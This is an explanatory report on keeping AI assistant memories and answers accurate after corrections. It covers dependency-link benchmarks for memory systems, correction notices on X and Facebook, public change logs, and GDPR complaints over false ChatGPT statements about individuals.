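Chae and colleagues then asked a model which stored items materially supported each conclusion, and used its answers as links. In the longest chains, following these links from a corrected fact reached only about half of the conclusions that depended on it. But across all chain lengths, it reached 95–100% of the conclusions that the correction had made stale.

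The table compares this record with four others, using figures averaged over the chain lengths. Where two figures appear, the first is for conclusions written by Luna and the second is for those written by DeepSeek.

| Links recorded | Stale conclusions reached | Conclusions still wrong at the end | Conclusions reworked per history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fact the rule used | 100% | 0% | 8.2 |
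| Those a model chose | 98%, 100% | 1%, 0% | 5.9, 6.0 |
| Facts that pointed towards the stored answer | 97%, 100% | 2%, 0% | 5.7, 5.8 |
| Facts that passed the but-for test | 83%, 85% | 17%, 14% | 3.3 |
| A random choice, as many as the model chose | 66%, 68% | 23%, 21% | 6.2, 6.3 |

The random record had as many correct and incorrect links as the model's record, so the choice of links matters more than their number. The but-for record failed for the same reason as in the supplier example. In 21% of cases, no single fact would have changed the answer.

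Chae and colleagues explain the model's success with the idea of a certificate, which has nothing to do with the supplier's certification. A certificate is a set of facts that is enough to force the conclusion, whatever the other facts turn out to be. Its size depends on the rule:

| Rule and facts | Smallest certificate |
|---|---|
| Certified or audited, both true | Either fact |
| Certified and audited, both true | Both facts |
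| Certified and audited, both false | Either fact |
| At least two of four, condition met | Two true facts |
| At least two of four, condition not met | Three false facts |
| A total of several amounts | Every amount |

Recording only a certificate therefore saves work when a conclusion has more support than it needs, but not when every input contributes to the result, as in a total or a pooled estimate in a meta-analysis.

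When the assistant had worked out an answer correctly, the model's links contained a certificate at least 99.8% of the time. Chae and colleagues also ran the whole process live, with the assistant reworking its answers after each correction. Recording one smallest certificate per conclusion cut the number of reworked answers from 10.8 per history to fewer than five, with almost no loss of accuracy.

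### When the method is guaranteed to work

Chae and colleagues prove that a memory with certificate links stays consistent after any sequence of corrections, including several at once, if these conditions hold:

1. The rules, and the facts each rule uses, stay fixed.
2. The system works out each conclusion correctly from what is in memory when it stores it.
3. The recorded links for each conclusion include a certificate.
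4. After a correction, the system reworks every conclusion that the links reach, starting with those closest to the corrected fact. It uses the current values of all the facts in the rule, including those with no recorded link, and records a new certificate.

The proof has two cases. If a correction doesn't reach a conclusion, the facts in that conclusion's certificate are unchanged and still force the same answer. If it does, the system recomputes the answer from current information.

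The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose "qualifies" is linked only to the certification. If the company corrects the audit record first, the system can safely leave the conclusion alone. But when the company later corrects the certification, the system must look up the audit again, or it could wrongly decide that the supplier still qualifies. So it has to keep the rule and be able to find every fact the rule uses. When the experimenters hid a quarter of the required facts from the assistant, the model's links reached only 80% of stale conclusions.

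Another limitation is that the proof shows only that conclusions will match the facts in memory, so an uncorrected error in those facts will still produce wrong conclusions.

The method's practical value depends on how much work it takes to record the links. DeepSeek used about 100,000 tokens per history to choose them, which saved only 2,100–2,500 tokens of repair work. (Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies usually charge for language models.) When ordinary software applied the rule, it could log the links in under two milliseconds per history. Such software is well suited to applying a purchasing rule, but not to drawing a judgement from a long email exchange.

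Chae and colleagues also tested questions that required looking up one fact to find the next. Almost every conclusion that depended on a corrected fact changed in these tests, so recording fewer links saved little, but stale conclusions did more harm. In 38 cases where an update invalidated a stored intermediate answer, leaving that answer in memory reduced Luna's accuracy from 92% to 55% and DeepSeek's from 97% to 76%. Removing it restored accuracy to the level of an assistant that had never stored the answer.

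### What current memory products do

Existing memory products often fail even at the easier task of using the newest version of a single fact. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) took real facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for, and stored each version with its year. A question about the current team matches every version about equally well. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the 468 test facts.

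Murshed then tested several memory systems on 150 of the facts and had a small model, Qwen 2.5 14B, answer from their search results.

| Memory system | First result gave the current value | Model answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stored, ordinary similarity search | 46% | 57% |
| Mem0, version 2.0.11 | 48% | 63% |
| Graphiti, as installed | 35% | 59% |
| Graphiti, with its own outdated marks respected | 83% | 89% |
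| LangMem | 77% | 83% |
| ERASE, with GLM-4.6 making the edits | 95% | 98% |

Graphiti, the graph software associated with the memory product Zep, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid. But its default search ignored the marks and returned the old facts. A developer who checked only the marks in the database would have missed the problem.

ERASE, a published method that Murshed rebuilt, has a model keep, rewrite or delete the stored facts most similar to each new one. It did best in this test, but its performance depends heavily on the model. When Qwen made the edits, searches returned no version of 13% of the facts, because Qwen had deleted entries that the new information did not mention. Even with GLM-4.6, the share of searches that returned the current fact first fell to 71% when later statements used a shortened name, because ERASE often failed to find the older entry.

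These tests involved explicitly stated facts. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested conclusions that don't appear in any record. In one example, an employee's record lists three trips abroad. A later message moves one hotel booking to a city in the employee's home country. The message mentions only hotels, but the number of foreign trips has fallen from three to two.

Gao and colleagues tracked 132 questions as such histories grew, checking whether systems that had answered correctly before a change also answered correctly afterwards. Four memory systems, including Mem0, did so for 82.4% of changes that a new record stated directly, but only 41.1% of those that followed indirectly. By the end of the histories, each system had failed to recover from between 66 and 79 of 106 changes.

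The model answered 58% of the 1,503 test questions correctly when it used an ordinary keyword search over the original records, compared with 30–48% when it used the four memory systems. When it received exactly the records it needed, it was right 96% of the time, so the memory systems were the main obstacle. The memory systems were cheaper because they gave the model less text to read. Answering all the questions cost $9–38, plus up to $2.57 to build the memories, compared with about $74 for keyword search.

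This suggests that an assistant should often keep the original records and work out important conclusions each time, rather than storing them. This avoids leaving outdated conclusions in memory, although the assistant may still miss some of the records it needs.

Users can also imply that a fact has changed without saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios. For example, a user might mention cycling to work and, months later, a broken leg. The assistant should then stop planning bicycle commutes, even though the user never withdrew the earlier statement. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 55.2% of the tests. When the new statement concerned the same matter as the old one, the model recognised the change 92% of the time if asked directly, but only 30% of the time if the question assumed that the old information still held. An assistant that has been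 told about the broken leg may therefore still write "a maintenance plan for my daily ride" if the user asks for one.

Most of the memory products scored below 10%, although they ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model that scored only 8.7% by itself. LightMem, the best of them, often found the old entry when new information arrived, but classified only 3.3% of the old entries it found as needing an update. Both versions stayed in memory, and a direct question usually retrieved the old one first.

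Some of the benchmark's reference answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the assistant is supposed to infer that the user has moved. The user might just be on holiday. Asking would be safer than silently changing the stored address.

### Noticing a change and working out the new answer

A memory system may find every affected conclusion and still replace one with another wrong conclusion. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with conclusions such as a list of the user's important contacts, defined as people with at least a certain number of recent one-off meetings. They then changed the definition and checked the conclusions that depended on it.

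A memory system that detected none of the changes gave the right value 7.5% of the time. Another detected nearly every change and used Qwen3.5-9B to recompute the values, but was right only 6.7% of the time. Final-answer accuracy alone would not show that the second system was better at detecting changes.

When working out a changed value required counting or filtering many records, none of the four small open-weight models got more than a quarter of the values right, while ordinary code got at least 91% right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 92% when it could see every relevant record, but used up to 44,000 tokens per value. Where a conclusion follows a definite rule, as in the supplier example, it is better to store the rule as a program and rerun it after each correction.

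### Overwriting, dating or tracing

A memory system can replace an old fact, keep it with dates, or follow links to the conclusions that depend on it. These methods can be combined, but they differ in the resources they use and in what remains in memory afterward.

| Method | Main cost | Typical error | What an auditor can later see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Identifying which old entry the new one replaces | Deletes the wrong entry, or leaves old conclusions in place | Only the current value |
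| Dated versions | More storage, and more text for the model to read | Uses an old version as if it were current, or leaves old conclusions in place | What the system believed at each date |
| Dependency-based repair | Recording links and reworking conclusions | Misses a link, or withdraws too much | Which facts supported a conclusion, if the system also keeps old versions |

Overwriting old entries gives the model the fewest chances to choose the wrong version. In Murshed's main test, overwriting left 467 entries in memory instead of 995, and Qwen answered 98% of questions correctly. When the memory kept every version and ranked the current one first, Qwen's accuracy was 33%, because the older versions were still in its context. Adding the year to each entry raised its accuracy to 98% too. Dated versions can therefore work as well as overwriting for single facts, if the dates are reliable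 and the model sees them.

An auditor is much worse off if the system overwrites a corrected fact. Suppose a company asks in December why the assistant recommended a supplier in March. If the system has replaced "certified" with "not certified" in the supplier's record, the recommendation will look careless, even though the assistant relied on a false record. Orogat and Mansour (2026) argue in *Is Agent Memory a Database?* that a memory should keep the source and time of every value, and preserve that history when it revises or archives an entry.

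A useful history shows both when a fact was true and when the system recorded it. With only a "last updated" date, an auditor can't tell whether the March record was right until the certification expired in May, or wrong from the start because the certification never existed.

Orogat and Mansour describe Mem0 as a system that overwrites or deletes facts. They describe Zep as one that keeps dated versions but updates a single link at a time, without reconsidering what depends on it. Because products change, a company should test the version it uses. Murshed found, for example, that version 2.0.11 of Mem0 no longer compared new facts with old ones when storing them.

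*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, which applies dependency-based repair to conversations. For each possible link between a premise and a conclusion, StateGraph uses a model to judge whether the conclusion would still hold if the premise did not. After a correction, it checks whether a conclusion has other support before withdrawing it. The researchers compared StateGraph with a simple similarity search and with their own version of CUPMem, a system by Chao and colleagues that decides whether old entries are outdated when new information arrives.

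| System | Valid conclusions wrongly withdrawn | Invalid conclusions missed | Tokens per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 31.4% | 73.5% | 3,500 | 45 |
| CUPMem | 10.6% | 29.6% | 90,600 | 341 |
| StateGraph | 5.2% | 10.8% | 12,500 | 92 |

Without the check for other support, StateGraph wrongly withdrew 21% of valid conclusions. The evidence is preliminary because the researchers wrote all 50 test cases themselves and did not record how many times they ran each system.

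In the supplier example, either fact is enough by itself for the supplier to qualify, so StateGraph's rules would class both links as weak. After the second correction, StateGraph would mark "qualifies" as uncertain instead of withdrawing it. That is a reasonable way to prompt someone to check, but StateGraph doesn't follow weak links any further, so the plan for the spring order could stay in place.

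Withdrawing too much also causes problems. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has finished one project and holds an audit receipt for another. If the receipt turns out to be invalid, the agent should change only the plans that depend on it. Resetting both projects would also remove the error, but the agent might then repeat work it had already finished.

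A certificate may be all the system needs for repair, but an auditor needs more. If the system links "qualifies" only to the certification, the auditor can't tell that the assistant also considered the audit. A company that has to explain its decisions should therefore log every fact the assistant used, and let the repair software use the smaller set in the certificate.

### Links that nobody recorded

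A dependency-based method can follow only the links it has recorded. StateGraph identified only 62.5% of the true links as candidates, so it had missed more than a third of them before it began checking candidates.

Even when a model cites its sources, its memory can miss conclusions that need updating. In MemShift, Xu and colleagues tested a memory that reworked a conclusion whenever there was a change to a record the model had cited or to another record in the same group. It missed 16.9% of the conclusions that needed to change after ordinary revisions and 32.4% after changes of definition. Most misses came from new records that became relevant later. For example, a list of important contacts can't cite a meeting that hasn't happened yet.

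The system can catch many of these cases by storing the conditions of the search along with the results. For the contact list, it would watch for new meetings in the relevant period and for old ones that no longer fall within it. This resembles Doyle's treatment of conclusions that rest on the absence of evidence. A simpler method is to rework the conclusion whenever anything in the calendar changes, but in the MemShift tests this meant reworking nearly every conclusion at every check.

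Links are also lost when a conclusion leaves the system. If a buyer copies "this supplier qualifies" into a spreadsheet, the assistant's memory contains no link to that copy.

### Actions already taken

Correcting a memory can stop a planned action. In one of the StateGraph examples, an assistant plans to schedule a review for Friday at 3pm, then learns that the user has a flight that afternoon. The system is designed to hold back the invitation and make a new plan. Wang and colleagues did not report results for such decisions, so it is not clear how reliably this works.

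If the purchasing assistant has already sent the spring order, correcting "qualifies" does not cancel the order. Ding and colleagues argue that commitments outside an agent's memory should remain traceable to the stored information that authorised them. The assistant could save the order number with the conclusion. When it withdraws the conclusion, it can then list the orders based on it for the purchasing manager.

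The manager still has to decide what to do about each one. An unshipped order may be easy to cancel, while goods already in use may need an inspection. Cancelling automatically could make matters worse, for instance if the supplier has since passed a new audit or the contract carries a penalty.

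## Telling people who saw the earlier version

The purchasing manager works with the assistant and can easily receive its list of affected orders. Most people who have read a mistaken statement are not in contact with its source. Social media companies can reach these readers more easily than news agencies can, because their platforms record who responded to a post. X, formerly Twitter, uses those records to send correction notices through Community Notes.

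### How Community Notes reaches earlier readers

On X, volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X says a note appears under the post once enough contributors "from different points of view" have rated it helpful. People who have sometimes disagreed in their past ratings must agree on the note, so a simple majority is not enough.

This rule makes it harder for one political camp to approve its own notes, but on divisive subjects the two sides may never agree. A Bloomberg analysis found that X displays fewer than 10% of submitted notes, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 74% of the proposed notes it considered accurate and justified never appeared (both cited in Social Media Today, 2026). Nobody receives an alert about a note that X does not display.

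A note on a post helps people who see the post later. To reach earlier readers, X began alerting anyone who had replied to, liked or reposted a post that later received a note, starting on 21 February 2023, according to Social Media Today (2023). Later that year it extended the alerts to the most popular posts, which the system had been unable to handle (Social Media Today, 2023).

X sends these alerts only after the note has been visible for 24 hours, though it alerts the post's author after six hours, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). The wait probably prevents some false alarms, since a note can lose its "helpful" rating as more people vote. But people who read the post without responding get no alert, even if they believed it.

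On 8 July 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced that X would also send a chat message to people who had interacted with a corrected post. He gave no launch date. A message may be harder to ignore than an alert, but it would go to mostly the same people.

Meta runs a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It has launched fully in the United States and is being tested in 16 Latin American countries. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company notifies "some people" who reposted the post, commented on it or asked for a note. Notifying people who asked for a note is sensible because they already doubted the post. For the first two weeks, a note can disappear and reappear as ratings change, so some people could receive a notice about a note that Meta no longer displays.

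### What the studies measure

Researchers can see from public data what happens to a post after a note appears on it. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) examined 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024, which users had reposted more than 431 million times in total.

Reposts tend to slow as a post ages, so just comparing reposts before and after a note would exaggerate its effect. Chuai and colleagues therefore matched posts that had notes with similar posts that did not, and measured how much more steeply reposts fell after a note appeared. Notes reduced later reposts by an average of 61.2%. The effect grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth. It was weaker for posts about health or politics and for posts from accounts with many followers.

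The effect on the total spread was much smaller, because most notes came late. Half took more than 18.1 hours to appear, while a post with a note typically received half of the reposts from its first 36 hours within 6.25 hours. Over those 36 hours, notes prevented an average of only 14.9% of reposts. The researchers estimated that notes would have prevented 52.3% if all had appeared two hours after posting, but that notes appearing after more than 24 hours would have made no measurable difference. ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours.

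Notes also increased the odds of authors deleting their posts by 94.3%. The share of posts deleted would rise by less than that, from 10% to about 18%, for example. Deleting a post stops it from spreading, but earlier readers can then no longer find the note there, which makes the alert more important.

None of these figures shows whether the alerts work. The 61.2% reduction covers the first 12 hours after a note appeared. If X already waited 24 hours before alerting people who had engaged with the post, those alerts can't have contributed to that reduction. The alerts to authors may have prompted some of the deletions.

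The median note takes 18.1 hours to appear and the alert takes another 24, so a typical alert would arrive about 42 hours after the post. A note that late would do little to slow the post's spread, but an alert could still correct the beliefs of people who had already shared it. No published study seems to have isolated that effect. X could measure it by withholding alerts from a random group of users for a few weeks, then comparing how many people in each group removed their reposts and how many still believed the claim.

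### Facebook's Covid-19 notices

Facebook tried correction notices on a large scale during the pandemic. In April 2020 it announced that it would message people who had liked, commented on or reacted to harmful Covid-19 falsehoods that it had since removed. The messages directed people to a list of myths debunked by the World Health Organization (WHO), according to Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020). Axios' *Facebook will notify users who engaged with coronavirus misinformation* (2020) reports that Facebook had seldom told users before then that they had engaged with false content, apart from Russian disinformation.

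The messages did not identify the post. Facebook told a UK parliamentary committee that it couldn't show these users a fact-check of what they had seen because the information "no longer exists". Engadget's *Facebook adds new notifications for COVID-19 misinformation* reports that critics found the wording vague. In an interview quoted by Android Community, Facebook product manager Valerio Magliulo later acknowledged that there "wasn't a clear link" between the message and the content people had interacted with.

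In December 2020 Facebook replaced the messages with notifications that showed a small image of the removed post, how the user had engaged with it, and why it was false. This let the company remove a post from public view and still keep enough of it to explain the correction.

Rosen says Facebook did research before the redesign but gives no figures for the effect of either version. He does report that when people saw warning labels on posts, 95% of the time they did not go on to view the content. That figure is for labels rather than the redesign, and he does not compare it with how often people viewed the same posts without labels.

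Correction notices can also need correcting. In February 2021, Facebook added the claim that Covid-19 was man-made to the list of falsehoods it removed. In May it stopped removing the claim, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin. Anyone who had received a notice about such a post in March would have needed another in May. A company that sends correction notices should record who received each one.

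### Experiments that resemble a notice

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by the political scientists Ethan Porter and Tom Wood, described in Avaaz's *Correcting the Record* (2020). They showed 2,000 Americans an imitation Facebook feed containing up to five false posts, then a second feed that could contain corrections of those posts. On average, 49.4% fewer people believed a false post if they had seen the correction than if they had seen only the post. The reduction ranged from 42% for a claim about 5G towers to 61.5% for an invented quotation from Donald Trump.

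Avaaz, a campaign group, commissioned the study while pressing platforms to send such corrections, though the researchers ran it independently. Participants could ignore the corrections, according to George Washington University's *Corrections On Facebook News Feed Reduces Misinformation*, but the corrections did appear in their feed. Recipients of a real notice may never open it. If one in five looked at it, and those who did responded like the participants, belief among all recipients would fall by only about 10%.

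When Avaaz tested its design, more than half of the testers did not believe the corrections because they had never heard of Facebook issuing any. An AI company's first correction notice could easily look like a scam, so the company should announce the scheme in advance and let users find each notice inside their account.

Psychologists who show people false stories in experiments have to tell them the truth afterwards, and this debriefing closely resembles a correction notice. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) showed readers of an Irish news site true and invented stories about Covid-19, then told them which were invented. A week later, the 1,547 people in the analysis were less likely to believe or remember the invented stories they had seen, and less susceptible to new ones.

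Greene and Murphy debriefed every participant because they did not want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic. Without an undebriefed group for comparison, some of the improvement could have come from fading memories. Fewer than half of the original participants completed the follow-up, and those who did may have paid more attention to the debriefing than the rest. Earlier research they cite suggests that a debriefing must address the particular falsehood and that a general one is usually not enough. That fits Facebook's experience with its vague messages and supports quoting the March answer in a notice to the patient.

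### From one post to many different answers

An AI company has an advantage over X in that it knows which account received each answer. It can therefore reach people who read an answer but took no visible action.

The company's task is harder in other respects. X attaches a note to one post that reads the same to everyone, while an assistant may describe the supplement trial to thousands of people in different words, accurately to some and inaccurately to others. Volunteers can't check those descriptions because the conversations are private, and Meta likewise excludes messages and private posts from Community Notes. So the company has to discover the error, perhaps from a retraction database or a user's complaint, and then find the conversations it affected.

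Outsiders can't easily tell how often AI companies notify users who saw an answer that was later corrected, since a message to a few thousand customers becomes public only if somebody shares it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish standards for how their models should behave, but these cannot replace a notice. They can require the assistant to admit a mistake and help repair the damage when a user returns, but the company has to decide to contact anyone who doesn't.

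### Searching ten million conversations

Suppose a company stores 10 million conversations, and 2,000 of them contain an answer that relied on the retracted supplement trial. The company uses a model to search the text. The search finds 90% of the affected conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

Right notices = 2,000 × 0.90 = 1,800

Wrong notices = 9,998,000 × 0.01 = 99,980

If the company sent a notice for every flagged conversation, fewer than 2% of the notices would be right. Unaffected conversations outnumber affected ones by almost 5,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more wrong notices than right ones. For half of the notices to be right, the search could wrongly flag no more than about one in 5,600 unaffected conversations (0.018%).

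Now suppose the assistant had recorded the identifier of every paper it used. The company looks up the retracted trial and finds 2,400 conversations. Of these, 1,700 relied on the trial, and the other 700 only mentioned it, for example in a list of studies the user had requested. The lookup misses another 300 affected answers because they came from the model's weights or from reviews that had pooled the trial, so the trial's identifier was never recorded for them. The company can notify the users in all 2,400 conversations or first run its search on those conversations.

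| | Search all the text | Look up the source | Look up the source, then search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right notices | 1,800 | 1,700 | 1,530 |
| Wrong notices | 99,980 | 700 | 7 |
| Affected conversations missed | 200 | 300 | 470 |
| Share of notices that are right | 1.8% | 71% | 99.5% |

The figures in the last column are too favorable, because conversations that mention the same trial are harder to tell apart than conversations about supplements and car repairs. If the search wrongly flagged 30% of the 700, 210 notices would be wrong, but 88% of all notices would still be right.

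Recorded sources also make human review practical. At one minute per conversation, checking the 101,780 that the full search flagged would take about 1,700 hours, while checking the 2,400 on the list would take 40. However, the lookup misses more affected people than the full search does. If the error is dangerous, the company could also give all users a warning addressed to anyone who asked about the supplement.

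The harm done by a wrong notice depends on what the user was originally told. Some recipients would never have heard of the trial, so the notice would introduce them to a false claim while correcting it, which seems fairly safe. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020, *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*) ran three experiments with 1,718 participants, correcting false claims that people were unlikely to have met before. A week later, people who had seen the corrections held no stronger misconceptions than a group that had seen neither the claims nor the corrections.

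A notice could do more damage if it leads people to doubt a sound answer. Someone whose doctor had prescribed vitamin D for a deficiency might stop taking it after reading that the assistant's advice on supplements was unreliable. Ecker and colleagues did not test this kind of mistake. To limit it, a notice should quote the sentence it corrects so that recipients can see whether the correction applies to them.

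### Privacy and deleted chats

A company that searches 10 million conversations for a health claim has to examine the private questions of millions of people the error never affected. Looking up a source exposes less, because the company opens only the conversations linked to that source. The company could reduce exposure further by copying Zotero's local check for retractions. An assistant's app could download the identifiers of corrected sources and check them against a list stored on the user's device. This would work only if the app kept that list and the user still had the device.

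A correction notice can reveal private information. A partner or an employer could read an email headed "Correction to your question about HIV medication". The system should tell the user by email only that a correction is waiting, and show the details after they sign in.

Notifying users about errors in deleted conversations is harder. Facebook removed the Covid-19 posts itself, so it could decide what to keep for its notices. A user who deletes a conversation about an illness presumably wants the company to forget it. A hidden list of the sources in deleted conversations would let the company send notices, but it would also preserve evidence of the illness. It would be better to ask users, when they delete a chat, whether the company may keep the source identifiers solely for corrections, and to tell them that they won't be notified of corrections to that chat if they decline.

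### Business customers

Many people use a model through another company's product. A pharmacy chain might build its own assistant on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The pharmacy would have its customers' names, but the model's developer might not, and could then notify only the pharmacy. Passing the correction on to customers shouldn't be left to the pharmacy's goodwill, since copies of AP's stories went uncorrected.

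The contract could require the pharmacy to pass on serious corrections and report when it has done so. Both companies would need to record an identifier for each answer, along with the model version and sources. The developer could then list the affected answers without learning who had received them.

Responsibility also depends on where the mistake came from. If the pharmacy supplied an outdated leaflet and the model summarised it accurately, only the pharmacy is likely to discover the error. The leaflet might have led to hundreds of wrong answers, but the developer would have no reason to look for them because the model worked correctly.

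### Too many notices

Wrong notices accumulate when a company makes many corrections. If the company runs 20 full-text searches in a year, each with the same error rates and the same proportion of affected conversations as before, a user with 500 stored conversations would have about 100 wrongly flagged and about two rightly flagged. The user would soon learn to ignore the notices, including the correct ones.

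Users can get too many correction notices, even if every notice is accurate. An assistant used for dozens of questions a day will make many small mistakes, and few people want a message about a misspelt actor's name. Reuters makes a useful distinction between corrections and refiles, which fix minor errors. Similarly, the company should message users about a mistake that could change what they do about their health, money, legal rights or safety. It can mark lesser mistakes in the saved conversation, where users will find them when they return.

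The age of the answer also matters. A voter who was given the wrong deadline needs to know before the real one passes, and a notice three months later is of little use. For superseded information, the company could ask users whether they want updates. Someone who asked about a supplement they take every day may want to know when the recommended dose changes, while someone who asked to settle an argument probably doesn't.

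X's plan to send chat messages may make its corrections harder to miss at first. But if X sends messages about trivial notes as well as important ones, users may come to ignore them all. A company should therefore measure whether people open its notices and act on them, as well as how many it sends.

### Public change logs

A public change log is a dated list of corrections and deliberate changes to an assistant. It can inform people the company can't contact, and people can use it to check whether a changed answer has been explained.

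The US government's chatbot on America.gov shows why people who saw an earlier answer need to be told when it changes. On 29 September 2026, the day Donald Trump launched it, the chatbot answered a question about widespread voter fraud in the 2020 presidential election by saying that federal assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". The next day it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

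It was unclear whether officials had changed the chatbot's settings. The White House told US media only that America.gov would "continue to be updated" to provide accurate information. The chatbot still contradicted at least one of Trump's claims, that the United States had its "worst inflation" ever under Joe Biden.

The first answer was accurate, so the change was not a correction. But someone who had read it on Tuesday and received a refusal on Wednesday could easily have concluded that the government had found a mistake. Senator Adam Schiff had already posted a screenshot of the chatbot's statement that Biden won the election, and that copy did not change either. If officials had deliberately restricted the chatbot, an honest entry in a log might have read:

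> 30 September 2026: We changed the chatbot's instructions so that it no longer answers questions about past elections. We found no errors in its earlier answers on this subject.

Readers would then know that the government had changed its policy and that the facts were the same. They could still object to the policy, and journalists could ask who ordered the change. The case for a log is especially strong when a government runs the assistant, because citizens have an interest in knowing which official information has become harder to get.

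One objection to a log is that it can't account for every difference, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions without anyone changing anything. The America.gov refusal might have been such a variation. Detailed entries about safeguards could also help people evade them. Logging corrected claims about named people could spread the claims further, so the log should leave out the names and the accusations. An operator can also hide a change by writing only "improved accuracy".

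The operator could answer the first objection by logging only decisions that people made. It would record new model versions, changed instructions, blocked subjects, removed sources and confirmed errors, but not every answer. For safeguards against serious misuse, it could give only the date and general subject.

Vague entries are harder to prevent. The operator could publish the system's answers to a fixed set of questions from before and after each change, asking each question several times because answers vary even when the system hasn't changed. Outsiders could repeat the questions, much as Full Fact did with its fact checks. If the answers on elections changed but the log entry read only "improved accuracy", anyone could see that the entry was incomplete.

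A log cannot replace individual notices, because few patients would think to look through it for their supplement. But if the assistant checks the log whenever it answers, it can explain to returning patients why the answer in June differs from the one in March, even if they have deleted the original conversation.

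## False statements about a person and the legal right to have them corrected

A wrong answer can harm the person it describes as well as the person who reads it. Under European Union law, people can demand that a company correct false data about them, and the company may then have to tell everyone who received the false version. The patient in the supplement example can't use this right, because the March answer was about a trial, not a person.

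The right to correction comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 5(1)(d) | The controller must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay |
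| 16 | A person can have inaccurate data about them corrected, and incomplete data completed, for example with an added statement |
| 18 | A person who disputes the data can stop most uses of it while the controller checks |
| 19 | The controller must tell each recipient of the data about a correction, erasure or restriction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |

Article 5(1)(d) covers outdated information as well as errors. Article 18 has a similar purpose to the Reuters advisory that editors are checking a story. Article 19 comes closest to requiring a correction notice, because recipients don't have to ask for one.

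### The wrong birth date

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority about OpenAI on behalf of an unnamed public figure. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly got his date of birth wrong instead of saying it didn't know. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to give him a copy of the data it held about him.

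According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could filter or block data when a prompt contained his name, but this would also remove all other information about him from ChatGPT's answers. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) adds that a block leaves the false date inside the system, and argues that the GDPR covers data a company uses internally as well as data it shows to others.

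noyb asked the authority to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy, order it to answer the request for data, make it comply with the GDPR and fine it. The authority tried to arrange a settlement first. In June 2024 OpenAI sent the complainant a further reply about his data, which noyb considered incomplete.

In September the authority decided that Austria was not solely responsible for the case. The regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads on cross-border complaints, and for OpenAI that country is Ireland. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, lists the complaint as pending. Its last entry, from 20 January 2025, records that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit.

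### The invented murder conviction

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role or criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT invented the crimes, but noyb's *Complaint* (2025) notes that it correctly gave his home town and number of sons. Those details could easily convince a neighbour that the rest was true.

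Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a template answer. On 20 March 2025 noyb took the case to the data protection authority in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and train the model further (fine-tune it) until it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for limits on the use of his data during the investigation and suggested a fine.

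In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI said the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved with online search. noyb agrees that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began searching the web for information about people. But the false claim may remain in the model, and the original conversation still existed when noyb filed the complaint. Adding search also did not correct the answers given to people who had already asked about Holmen.

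Ireland's commission had taken over the complaint by 30 June 2025, according to noyb's case log. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the complaint as still pending. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), by Per Meyerdierks and Marek Steffen Jansen, reports that the commission was still handling it on 14 October 2026, almost 19 months after noyb filed it.

Italy's data protection regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several breaches, including one of the accuracy principle. The Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

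A complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission gives some idea of what OpenAI will do voluntarily. The commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns someone who asked OpenAI for all the personal data about them that it had used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data has no index of people, but that it could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, and had not found this person's. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The commission closed the case when the complainant raised no further objection.

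Such a filter would probably not have helped Holmen. It removes text about a person from the training data, but his conviction never happened, so the data would have contained text about it only if someone else had invented the same story.

### Whether a model stores personal data

If the weights contain personal data, Holmen has a strong case for making OpenAI change the model. If only the output counts as personal data, a filter or a web search might be enough.

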